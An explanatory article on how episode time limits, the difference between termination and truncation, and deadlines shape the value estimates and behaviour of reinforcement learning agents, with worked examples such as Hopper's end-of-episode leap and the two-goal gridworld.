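# How Time Limits and Episode Endings Change the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents

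## Episodes, time limits and value estimates

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. After each action it receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts it shifts toward actions that bring higher totals. Most of this training happens in episodes, each a single run from a reset to a stop. Often the training software sets a time limit, ending the episode after a fixed number of steps, T, and resetting the environment to a starting position.

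People set such limits because a simulated robot can otherwise wander in circles indefinitely, and because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations than one long run would. The limit also changes what the agent learns. Near the end of an episode, a fall loses the agent little reward because little is left to earn. And if the training software treats every time-out as the end of all reward, the agent's predictions of future reward can be too low. Whether either effect is a fault depends on what the designer wanted the limit to do.

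### A hopping robot

One example is Hopper, a standard test task in Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's reference page, *Hopper*, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. The goal is to hop forward. At every step the agent picks an action, which in Hopper is three numbers that set the torque at the three hinges. It bases that choice on the state, a description of the current situation. In Hopper the state is 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities.

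After each step, the hopper earns a reward of 1 point for being upright plus its forward speed in meters per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A hopper moving at 2 meters per second collects about 3 points per step. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time, so the default limit of 1,000 steps stops the episode after eight seconds. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that determines how likely it is to choose each action in a given state.

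Most of the theory assumes that the state has the Markov property, meaning it contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. A task with this property is a Markov decision process, the field's standard formal model. Hopper's 11 numbers nearly meet this requirement for the body, since posture and velocity largely determine how it will move under a given torque, but they don't include how much time remains. An upright hopper produces the same 11 numbers at step 10 as at step 999 if its posture and velocity are the same, although it has 990 steps left in the first case and one in the second.

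### Returns, value estimates and bootstrapping

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Write r₁ for the reward after the next step, r₂ for the one after that, and so on. Then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further away they are. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, part of an early survey of the field, say it can be read as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, an endless stream of 1 point per step adds up to 100. The discount factor also sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent learns to count rewards. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (less than a second in Hopper) still counts for a little over a third of its full value,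 and one 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth.

To choose well now, the agent needs some idea of the return that each situation leads to. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the return to expect from s if the agent keeps following its policy. Nobody hands the agent this number, so it learns a value estimate. One method is to wait until the episode is over and add up what actually came in. Bootstrapping is quicker: the agent updates the estimate for one state with its own estimate for the next. After a step that brought reward r and led to state s′, the one-step update target is

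y = r + γV(s′)

and training nudges V(s) toward y. Suppose the current estimate for s is 90, the reward is 1 and the estimate for s′ is 95. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 95, or about 95, and the estimate for s goes up. If no reward can follow the step, nothing remains to estimate and the target is just y = r.

Each estimate depends on the next one, so a wrong value at the last step of an episode affects the estimate for the step before it, then the one before that.

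Two algorithms recur throughout the subject, Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Q-learning keeps a value estimate for every action in every state and moves each estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots, including Hopper. PPO adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value estimate, and it limits how much the training objective can gain from changing the policy in one update.

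PPO collects experience in segments of fixed length, which can be much shorter than an episode, and uses the value estimate of a segment's last state in place of the rewards that come afterwards. The algorithm can therefore handle an arbitrary cut in the data, provided that the software marks the cut as arbitrary.

### Termination and truncation

A Hopper episode can end because the robot falls. The environment stops the run if the torso drops to 0.7 meters or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). This is a termination, which means the ending is part of the task and no reward can follow it, so the correct target for the last step is just the reward for that step, y = r.

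If the hopper is still upright at step 1,000, the time limit ends the episode. This is a truncation, a stop imposed from outside while the task could have continued. The target should include the value of the last state, which is the discounted reward the hopper would have earned by continuing. For example, if a hopper stands still and collects 1 point per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its value is 100 at every step. The correct target at the cut-off is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the target is 1 if the software records the cut-off as a termination.

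The safer way to tell a termination from a truncation is to check whether the ending is part of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a time limit that is inherent to the task as a termination, while a robot leaving its permitted area can count as a truncation, even though its position triggered the stop. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies endings by their trigger, with terminations depending on the state the agent has reached and truncations on elapsed time. That distinction works for Hopper but misleads in cases like the two above.

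For years, the standard software made this hard to get right. Gym, the OpenAI library from which Gymnasium descends, returned a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending and put the cause in a separate field that many programmers never read. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly (a DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network). Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers rejected changes that would have let old code keep running, because programmers would not have noticed that it was wrong.

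The one correct tutorial came from TensorFlow Agents, a Google library whose environments return a discount factor at each step in place of "done". A termination is a last step with a discount of zero, which removes all later rewards from the value estimate, and a truncation is a last step with the ordinary γ. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) presents a general framework in which the discount can vary over time and between transitions, with the ordinary endless task as a special case.

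### Deciding what the limit means

Anyone who sets a time limit must first decide whether it is part of the task. In a time-limited task, the hopper should get as much reward as it can within 1,000 steps (eight seconds), and nothing after that matters. In a time-unlimited task, the hopper should keep going, and the limit is only a convenience for training. The simulator is the same in both cases, so its code doesn't show which task is intended. If it would matter that the hopper fell over at step 1,001, the task is time-unlimited.

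Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives as two different returns. With t steps gone and n = T − t steps left, they are

time-limited return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

time-unlimited return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … without end

The time-limited sum is finite as long as each reward is, so γ can be 1, which counts every reward in full. The time-unlimited sum generally needs γ below 1 to be finite. For the hopper that stands still and earns 1 point per step, the two sums at γ = 0.99 compare as follows.

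| Steps left | Time-limited return | Time-unlimited return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 |

The choice makes almost no difference at the start of an episode. It matters over the last few hundred steps, where the two objectives can lead to different behavior. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, the car can cross it without penalty on a course that would end in a crash a moment later. If it is a truncation, the agent has to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over the laps that count.

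The horizon can also change which action is best at the first step, even when the environment stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues construct a small environment with three paths, which give 2, 10 and 11 points per step, with the larger rewards starting later. An agent that counts only the first five steps should take the path that gives 2, because the other two give nothing in that time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, the path that gives 10 is slightly better than the path that gives 11, at 59.0 against 58.5. The path that gives 11 is best if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward.

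The agent's input should include the remaining time in a time-limited task, while in a time-unlimited task the value estimate has to include rewards expected after the cut-off. Gymnasium's defaults are closer to the time-unlimited case, because the standard time-limit component reports "truncated" when the steps run out, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* shows. If the time limit is part of the task, the designer has to make sure that the learning code treats that signal as a termination.

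Plenty of real work falls in between. A company may cap what an agent can spend in one session, while the work itself continues the next day from wherever it stopped. The cap is real, and so is the future. The return for such a session has two parts:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s_end)

where s_end is the state in which the session leaves the work. Pardo and colleagues use this same split to rewrite the value of a time-unlimited task, so a capped session that is certain to resume is a time-unlimited task cut into pieces. If the work resumes only with probability p, the last term shrinks to pγⁿV(s_end). For the standing hopper with ten steps left and an even chance of resuming, that gives 9.6 + 45.2, or about 55, roughly halfway between the two pure cases.

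In the mixed case, V(s_end) has to estimate the value of the work as it will be when the next session starts, so it should exclude anything the pause destroys. When pauses destroy something, the best action depends on the remaining budget, so the agent's input should include it, just as it would include a deadline.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in optimal control and dynamic programming, the mathematics of planning a sequence of decisions, had long known that the remaining time matters. The classical method for a problem with a deadline is backward induction. It finds the best action for the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, uses that result to find the best action with two steps left, and works back to the start. The resulting policy depends on the time left as well as on the state. But backward induction needs a model of the environment, which a reinforcement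 learning agent usually doesn't have at the start.

Reinforcement learning developed mostly around problems with no time limit and discounted rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues recommended the finite-horizon model for systems with a hard deadline, but they observed that a main reason the discounted model received so much attention was that it was easier to handle mathematically.

Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, returned to finite-horizon problems and showed that adding time to the state and running a standard algorithm works but wastes what the designer already knows about the environment. If the environment's dynamics do not change over time, each observed step carries information about every possible amount of remaining time, but a standard algorithm uses it for only one. Garçia and Ndiaye (1998), in *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in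 Finite-Horizon*, compared learning algorithms built for finite-horizon problems.

Little of this had reached common practice by 2018, when Pardo and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The popular robot benchmarks in Gym at the time, including Hopper, had default time limits. Standard PPO treated those limits as terminations, but the agent's input did not include the time. An agent with a real deadline therefore could not tell when it was near, and an agent meant to continue indefinitely learned from targets that counted no reward after the limit.

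The mistake was easy to miss because agents often did fairly well anyway. In the Atari games that many researchers used as tests, the limit was five minutes of play, and agents hardly ever reached it. On the robot tasks, an untrained agent falls long before step 1,000, so the time limit starts to interfere only once the agent performs well. In Pardo and colleagues' training curves for tasks such as the two-legged Walker2d, standard PPO at first matched a version that received the remaining time, then leveled off.

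## Working out what the best policy does as time runs out

An agent that crashes loses only the reward it would still have earned, so an agent that maximizes its expected return will accept larger risks as the deadline gets closer, even if it has no preference for risk in itself. Backward induction shows when the best action changes.

### When a shortcut is worth the risk

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step. At any step it may take a shortcut, which earns 1 extra point but has a 10% chance of ending the episode right after that step. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. Write V(n) for the expected return with n steps left if the agent always chooses the better action. Then V(0) = 0, and the two actions are worth

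safe step = 1 + V(n − 1)

shortcut = 2 + 0.9 × V(n − 1)

The shortcut brings a guaranteed extra point but a 10% chance of losing V(n − 1), so it is better when V(n − 1) is below 10. With one step left, there is no future reward to lose, so the agent takes the shortcut for 2 points and V(1) = 2. The agent can then use V(1) to compare the two actions with two steps left, and repeat the process for larger numbers of steps.

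| Steps left | Reward at stake, V(n − 1) | Safe step | Shortcut | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.42 | Shortcut |
| 4 | 5.42 | 6.42 | 6.88 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 6.88 | 7.88 | 8.19 | Shortcut |
| 6 | 8.19 | 9.19 | 9.37 | Shortcut |
| 7 | 9.37 | 10.37 | 10.43 | Shortcut |
| 8 | 10.43 | 11.43 | 11.39 | Safe step |

With more than eight steps left, the amount at stake is even larger, so the agent takes the shortcut only in the last seven steps. In general, the best policy takes a shortcut worth g extra points with crash probability q when V(n − 1) is below g/q. If the crash probability in the example falls to 5%, the threshold rises to 20 and the agent takes the shortcut in the last 14 steps.

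In a 1,000-step episode, the best policy earns 1,003.4 points on average, only slightly more than the 1,000 that an agent earns by never taking the shortcut. But the best policy crashes in 52% of episodes, since the chance of surviving seven shortcuts is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Someone who monitors only the average return would hardly notice the difference between the two policies.

The risky phase also has the same length whether the limit is 100 steps or 10,000. Optimal control has a general version of this result called the turnpike property, named after the American toll highway. A driver on a long trip does best to get onto the highway, stay on it most of the way and leave it near the destination. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, describe the same pattern in many control problems, where the best path moves to the best steady state, stays near it and may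 leave it toward the end. The total time away from the steady state has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the length of the horizon. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) makes explicit that the property concerns long horizons. In the shortcut example, a limit of seven steps or fewer would make the whole episode an end phase.

Faulwasser and Grüne give the example of a fishery where the controller sets the fishing rate and the water can sustain a fish density of at most 5. In the middle of the period, the best policy holds a steady state with a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. Near the end it switches to the maximum rate of 5, because fish left in the water after the deadline add nothing to the objective. In a variant with a large reward for the final stock, the best policy lets the density rise at the end. The policy leaves the steady state because the objective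 values the final stock at more or less than it is worth in the steady state. An episode in which all reward stops at the time limit matches the first version of the fishery, because its final state has no value.

### Fixed and random endings

Suppose instead that the shortcut agent has no fixed limit, and each step has a 1% chance of being the last. The episode then lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that has survived 500 steps can still expect 100 more, so the best action in a given situation doesn't depend on how many steps have passed.

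Let c be the probability that the episode continues after a step. Always taking the safe step is worth 1/(1 − c), and always taking the shortcut is worth 2/(1 − 0.9c). With an average lifetime of 100 steps (c = 0.99), the values are 100 and 18.3, so the agent should never take the shortcut. With an average lifetime of five steps (c = 0.8), they are 5 and 7.1, so it should always take it. The best policy changes at an average lifetime of 11 steps.

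The discount factor γ has the same effect on the calculation as c, which fits the interpretation of γ as the probability of living another step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that a known, constant risk of stopping leads to ordinary discounting. So an agent with γ = 0.8 and no deadline should always take the shortcut, for the same reason as the agent that expects to live five steps. Adding γ = 0.99 to the original example with a deadline doesn't change the agent's behavior, and it still takes the shortcut in the last seven steps.

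If the risk of stopping is constant but the agent doesn't know how large it is, the best policy can become more careful over time. Every step survived is evidence that the risk is low, so the agent has more expected future reward to protect. Fedus and colleagues show that under this kind of uncertainty, the discount factor falls more slowly for distant rewards, for example as 1/(1 + kt) for a reward t steps away.

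Many designers randomize the time limit within a range, but this doesn't remove the deadline effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats discounting as a chance of moving to a terminal state, and allows that chance to vary over time. A limit drawn evenly from the range 901 to 1,000 fits this description, because the chance of stopping is zero before step 901, 1% at that step, and higher at each later step until it reaches 100% at step 1,000. If the shortcut agent knows how many steps have passed, its best policy is to start taking the shortcut at step 985. The risky phase can therefore last up to 16 steps, compared with seven when the limit is fixed.

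In all these cases, the ending matters because it removes future reward from the agent's calculation. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compares returning the agent to the start with a fixed probability r per step against returning it every 1/r steps. In both versions, the software leaves the reset out of the value update, so resets change which situations the agent practices but not which policy is optimal, at least for agents that store a separate value for every state and action.

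### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues built a small environment to isolate the effect of a deadline. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 point at every step after the jump. Jumping with n steps left therefore gives a total of 1 − (n − 1) points, which is 1 on the last step, 0 on the step before it, and negative any earlier. With a limit of T steps, the best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump. An agent that cannot tell how much time remains cannot do this, and for any limit longer than one step its best feasible policy is to stay in A.

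When the agent jumps late, it is following the same plan it would choose at the first step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call preferences time-consistent if plans made earlier still look best later. A fixed lifetime has this property, but a window of constant length that moves along with the agent does not. For example, if an agent in state A has a ten-step moving window, its best plan is to wait nine steps and then jump. One step later the window has moved, and the best plan is again to wait nine steps and then jump, so the agent never jumps. Kaelbling and colleagues call this receding-horizon control. A designer can use it to make an agent look only a short way ahead without creating a last moment, although the agent may keep postponing things it plans to do.

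### The Queue of Cars

In the Queue of Cars, another environment from Pardo and colleagues, the agent drives a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. At each step it can stay in the queue or overtake. Staying moves it forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80%, but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode and a 10% chance of leaving the car where it is. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit, so crashing has no direct penalty.

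Without discounting, the value of a state is simply the probability of reaching the exit in time. One slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking gives 80% and staying gives 50%. With two steps left, the agent that stays in the queue has a 50% chance of getting out at once and, if that fails, can still overtake on the last step:

stay = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

overtake = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

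Staying is now slightly better because a collision would waste the second attempt. The same calculation for positions farther back gives the following.

| Steps left | One slot away | Two slots away | Three slots away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtake, 80% | Too late | Too late |
| 2 | Stay, 90% | Overtake, 64% | Too late |
| 3 | Stay, 95% | Overtake, 78% | Overtake, 51% |
| 4 | Stay, 98% | Stay, 87% | Overtake, 68% |
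| 5 | Stay, 99% | Stay, 92% | Stay, 77% |

When the car is one slot away, overtaking is best only on the final step. When it is two slots away, overtaking is best with two or three steps left. With only one step left at that distance, the car can no longer get out, and the two actions are equally good because a collision carries no penalty. This last case would matter a good deal in a real car, because the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid a pointless collision once it has missed its chance.

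Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on the full nine-slot problem. The agent that received the remaining time learned to base its choices on both time and distance. Standard PPO agents could only learn a fixed choice for each position, and they learned different poor strategies depending on the random seed.

### The photo finish

The best-known example of a deadline effect is the leap that Pardo and colleagues observed in Hopper, the one-legged robot described earlier. They limited each episode to 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds, and gave the agent the remaining time as an extra input. The agent learned to hop forward efficiently and then leap just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

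A rough calculation shows why the leap has to come so late. Suppose a hopper moves at 2 meters per second, earning about 3 points per step, and a leap would add 0.5 meters per second for 20 steps before ending in a fall. The extra speed would earn 10 points, but the hopper would lose about 3 points for each step left after the fall. The leap therefore increases the total reward only if the fall comes no more than three steps before the time limit. An agent needs precise information about the time to learn this, and the agent without that input did not learn to leap.

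### Goals with a threshold and losses with a cap

None of these agents is risk-seeking in the usual sense of preferring a gamble to a sure amount at least as large as the gamble's average return. At the last step, the shortcut carries no risk to the reward, because the agent gets 2 points whether or not it crashes. The same agent will always choose the safe step over a gamble with a lower average return, however little time is left.

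An agent that must reach a threshold by the deadline should sometimes choose an action that earns fewer points on average. Suppose it needs 10 points and nothing else counts. At each step it can take 1 point for certain or a 10% chance of 5 points, which is worth half a point on average. If it has 9 points with one step left, it should take the certain point and succeed. If it has 5 points with one step left, it should gamble, because the certain point would leave it short of 10. An agent that maximizes expected total points would take the certain point in both situations.

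The classic version, used in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, is a gambler who must repay a loan shark. Dubins and Savage showed that in a fair or unfavorable game, the gambler has the best chance of reaching the target with bold play, staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. Suppose the gambler has $25, needs $100 and wins even-money bets 45% of the time. Bold play succeeds if the first two bets win, which happens about 20% of the time. Betting $1 at a time succeeds about once in 3.5 million attempts, because the house edge applies to many more bets. Bold play is risk-seeking with respect to money, since it leaves the gambler with $20.25 on average, less than the $25 the gambler would keep by not playing.

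Dubins and Savage's gambler can play for as long as the money lasts. A deadline can force bold play even in a favorable game. Suppose the gambler starts with $25, wants $100, and wins 55% of bets. With no time limit, $1 bets reach the target in more than 99% of attempts. With only two bets allowed, the gambler has to stake everything twice and succeeds 30% of the time. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* proves that bold play is optimal in games with limited playing time if the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. However, *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports a finding by Chen, Shepp and Zame that bold play can stop being the best strategy if the target grows with every bet, even though that growth gives the gambler a reason to hurry.

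Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved the corresponding problem for an investor who wants to maximize the probability of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, extended his approach to investors with different degrees of risk aversion by accounting for how far the investor falls short. The same idea is useful in reward design, because partial credit for a near miss weakens the incentive to gamble that a pass-or-fail score creates.

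A cap on losses can also make a bad gamble attractive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budgets rise and fall with their rewards. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero, but it doesn't have to cover any loss beyond its budget. In one example, the agent starts with $1 and repeatedly chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin is worth nothing on average, but a single flip is worth $4.50 to an agent that can lose only its last dollar.

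With three rounds to play, starting with the gold coin gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better start, because going bankrupt would mean losing nine more rounds of income. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with a small enough budget ignores the size of possible losses when the end is close. They call this "risk seeking", noting that their use of the term differs from the standard one.

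### When a deadline makes the agent cautious

Future gains shrink near a deadline, as future losses do, so an action that gives up reward now for a later gain becomes less attractive. In a gridworld from Pardo and colleagues with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, each move loses 1 point, standing still loses nothing and the episode ends after three steps. If the agent is two moves from the larger goal with two steps left, it should go, for a total of 48 points. With one step left, it cannot arrive in time, so moving would only lose a point. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to stand still in such cases, while the standard agent always headed for the nearest goal.

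Exploration also loses value as time runs out. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds should explore more the longer the game lasts. Suppose one machine is known to pay 1 point 60% of the time, and nobody has tried the other, so its chance of paying 1 point is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With four plays left, trying the new machine first gives an expected 2.43 points, compared with 2.40 from playing only the known one. With three left, it gives 1.78 compared with 1.80, so the agent should stick to the known machine. If a tester sees an agent turn passive or repetitive near the end of an episode, the cause may therefore be the shrinking time left, which can also make an agent reckless.

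### Whether the photo finish is a mistake

The photo finish is arguably correct behavior rather than a training failure. The designer asked for as much reward as possible within 300 steps, and the agent gets it by leaping. Sprinters also lean forward at the line, even though they couldn't keep running in that position. If the task really ends at step 300, an agent that stays upright earns less reward.

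I think this argument is correct about the learning algorithm and leaves open whether the designer chose the right objective.

 

If a robot is meant to keep moving, a policy that ends in a fall is "not viable", as Pardo and colleagues put it. The mistake is to train the robot on the time-limited return when the task has no time limit.

Even when the time limit is real, the crash may do harm that the return doesn't count. A physical hopper that dives at the finish has to be repaired. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages money for a company. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent's rewards stop, but its human owners may still be liable for the debts. They also consider people who care about a longer period than the agent does, and show that a longer planning horizon can make the agent switch from the risky action to the safe one.

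If the reward doesn't account for crashes, the designer can add a penalty for them. In the shortcut example, a penalty of 5 points for crashing cuts the risky phase from seven steps to four, and any penalty above 10 removes it, even at the last step. This works only if the agent bears the penalty. In the budget problem from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, a larger penalty for ruin has no effect on an agent that can't lose more than it has. The designer has to make the safe alternatives more rewarding instead, which is possible only if some available action rules out the bad outcome.

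A simple check is to run some test episodes past the training limit, without signaling this to the agent, and count the falls just after the limit. If the limit is 300 steps, a robot that is upright at step 300 in every episode but on the ground by step 320 has learned to use the deadline. Its average return over 300 steps would not show this.

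## Showing the agent how much time is left

A hopper can save its leap for the last few steps only if its input shows when the episode will end. Leaving a real time limit out of the input also distorts the value estimates the agent uses earlier in the episode.

### How a hidden limit distorts the value estimate

Suppose a hopper stands still for a whole 1,000-step episode and earns 1 point per step. The limit is part of the task, so the software correctly treats it as a termination. The hopper's 11 numbers are the same at every step, so the agent has one value estimate, V, for the whole episode. The update target is 1 + 0.99V after each of the first 999 steps and 1 after the last step, when the episode stops. Training pulls V toward both targets, and it settles at about 91. The correct value is 100 at the start of the episode and 1 at the last step.

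An agent that can't see how much time is left faces state aliasing, where different situations look identical to it. Pardo and colleagues picture a time-limited task as a stack of T copies of the environment, one for each step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and an action in the last copy ends the episode. Without a clock, the agent can see where it is within a copy but not which copy it is in, so the episode sometimes seems to stop at random.

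How often episodes seem to stop in a given state depends on what the agent does. If the limit is ten steps and the agent never leaves its starting state, one in ten of its steps there ends the episode, but if it always leaves immediately, no episode ends there. The estimate for the starting state can therefore shift as the policy changes, even though the environment stays the same. This particularly affects algorithms such as DQN that reuse stored experience, because the old data reflect how often episodes stopped in each state under an earlier policy.

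### The Two-Goal Gridworld

The gridworld described earlier shows how far the problem can spread. It has goals worth 50 and 20 points, a penalty of 1 point per move and a limit of three steps. Pardo and colleagues started each episode in a random cell and trained a Q-learning agent on random actions, with a discount factor of 0.99.

From a cell next to the large goal, one move always earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, however much time is left, so the estimate there is correct. From any cell farther away, the agent has one, two or three steps left, each about a third of the time. With two or three left, the episode continues after the move, and the update includes the value of the next cell. With one left, the agent only pays for the move. The estimate therefore settles at

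V(cell) = ⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × V(next cell)) + ⅓ × (−1)

which simplifies to −1 + 0.66 × V(next cell). Starting from 49, this gives 31.3 for a cell two moves from the large goal, 19.7 for three moves and 12.0 for four. The table compares these estimates with the correct values, counting only the large goal.

| Moves to the goal | Estimate without a clock | Correct, 3 steps left | Correct, 1 step left | Correct, no time limit |
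|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

Beyond the first cell, the estimates are wrong in all of these cases. The fourth cell has a value of 12, although no agent can make four moves in three steps. If the small goal is also out of reach, the agent does best there by standing still for 0 points, because walking toward the goal loses 3 points. In a larger grid, the same formula gives positive values up to seven moves from the goal, so the agent would set off from those cells too.

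These estimates explain why the standard agent heads for the closest goal even when it can't arrive in time, while the agent with a clock stands still in such cases. Pardo and colleagues trained a third agent, which has no clock but continues its value estimate past the cut-off (the subject of the next section). It always heads for the large goal, which is the best policy for a task with no time limit.

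In this gridworld, an agent that starts with all three steps can follow the best time-limited policy without a clock. It walks toward a goal if one is at most three moves away and otherwise stands still. The standard agent could follow this fixed rule but doesn't learn it, because its value estimates during training are wrong.

Bootstrapping spreads the value to distant cells. Methods that wait for the complete return of each episode, such as the policy-learning method REINFORCE, avoid this error because no episode that starts four moves away includes the 50 points. But without a clock, they still can't learn a policy that depends on the time, such as the late jump in the Last Moment problem.

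### Adding the clock to the input

The usual fix is to give the agent the remaining time as an extra input. If t steps of a T-step limit have passed, the remaining time is T − t. For PPO, Pardo and colleagues scaled this value to lie between −1 and 1.

1. At each step, compute x = 2(T − t)/T − 1, which falls from 1 at the start to −1 at the limit.
2. Append x to the state, for both the policy and the value estimate. Hopper's 11 numbers become 12.
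3. Treat the time limit as a termination. The update target is r on the last step and r + γV(s′, n − 1) on every other step, where n is the number of steps left before the action.

The agent now receives a different input for an upright hopper at step 10 (x = 0.98) than at step 999 (x = −0.998). If the learning code skips the third step and bootstraps at the time limit, the agent sees how much time is left but still learns the objective of a task without a deadline.

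If the limit never changes, elapsed time works as well as remaining time, because the agent can work out one from the other. Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* describes a wrapper, TimeAwareObservation, that adds the number of steps taken to the observation, either as a whole number or scaled from 0 to 1. One line of its documentation calls this number "remaining timesteps", but in the examples it counts up from 0. SB3-Contrib, an add-on to the Stable-Baselines3 library, has an equivalent wrapper that counts down from 1 to 0, as shown in *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*.

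If the limit varies between episodes, the safest input is the number of steps left, divided by a constant such as the longest limit in training. Elapsed time isn't enough, because an agent at step 200 may have 100 steps left or 800. Time as a fraction of the episode's own limit isn't enough either, since half the time left can mean 150 steps or 500. If the limit is random and the agent can't know it in advance, an exact countdown is impossible. Elapsed time is still useful if the chance of stopping changes during the episode, but not if that chance is known and constant.

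For a physical robot, Pardo and colleagues suggest using real clock time instead of a step count. Suppose a robot has ten seconds and normally takes 20 steps per second, or 200 steps in total. If its computer slows to 16 steps per second, time runs out after 160 steps, while a step counter still shows 40 left. *Chronos Policy* (2026) uses physical time for a related problem, delays in sensing and control. Its policies receive the times when the robot captured its observations and when its actions should take effect. This made them more robust to timing mismatches, both in simulation and on real robots.

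The same approach works for other budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), language-model agents read their remaining budget in the text of each observation.

Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, report that adding time inputs to a trained robot policy and then continuing reinforcement learning can destabilize training and destroy the efficient behavior the policy had learned. They instead trained a new policy, with the extra inputs, to imitate the old one, and then resumed reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on time.

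### A separate estimate for each number of steps left

In a small environment, the agent can instead keep one table of values for each number of steps left. This is how the time-aware agent in the Two-Goal Gridworld worked. Write Qₙ(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s with n steps left. The update targets are

Q₁(s, a): r

Qₙ(s, a): r + γ × the highest value of Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′) over the next actions a′

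Using a separate table for each amount of remaining time keeps the targets from conflicting. This method is backward induction, except that the agent learns from experience instead of a model.

Harada's version, Q_T-learning, uses each observed step to update all the tables at once. Suppose the gridworld agent moves from a cell two moves from the large goal to the cell next to the goal. The target is −1 in the table for one step left, because the episode would then be over. It is −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5, in the tables for two and three steps left.

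This shortcut works only if the environment behaves the same way at every step. If traffic gets heavier toward the end of a delivery shift, the result of a move early in the shift is a poor guide to the result of the same move later. Pardo and colleagues added time as an input partly because doing so also works in environments that change over time.

A changing environment also requires more data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bounds on the number of samples needed by agents that learn a model of the environment and then plan with it. If the dynamics can differ at every step, the bound grows with the fourth power of the time limit. For a discounted task with fixed dynamics, it grows with the third power of 1/(1 − γ), which acts as the horizon. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 16 in the first case and by 8 in the second.

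De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, used separate value estimates for a different purpose, to make learning more stable. Ordinary bootstrapping updates an estimate using itself, so errors can feed back and grow. The risk is greatest when a neural network or other approximation stores the values and the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about. With separate estimates, none feeds back into itself, because the value for ten steps depends only on the value for nine, and so on down to zero steps, where the value is exactly 0.

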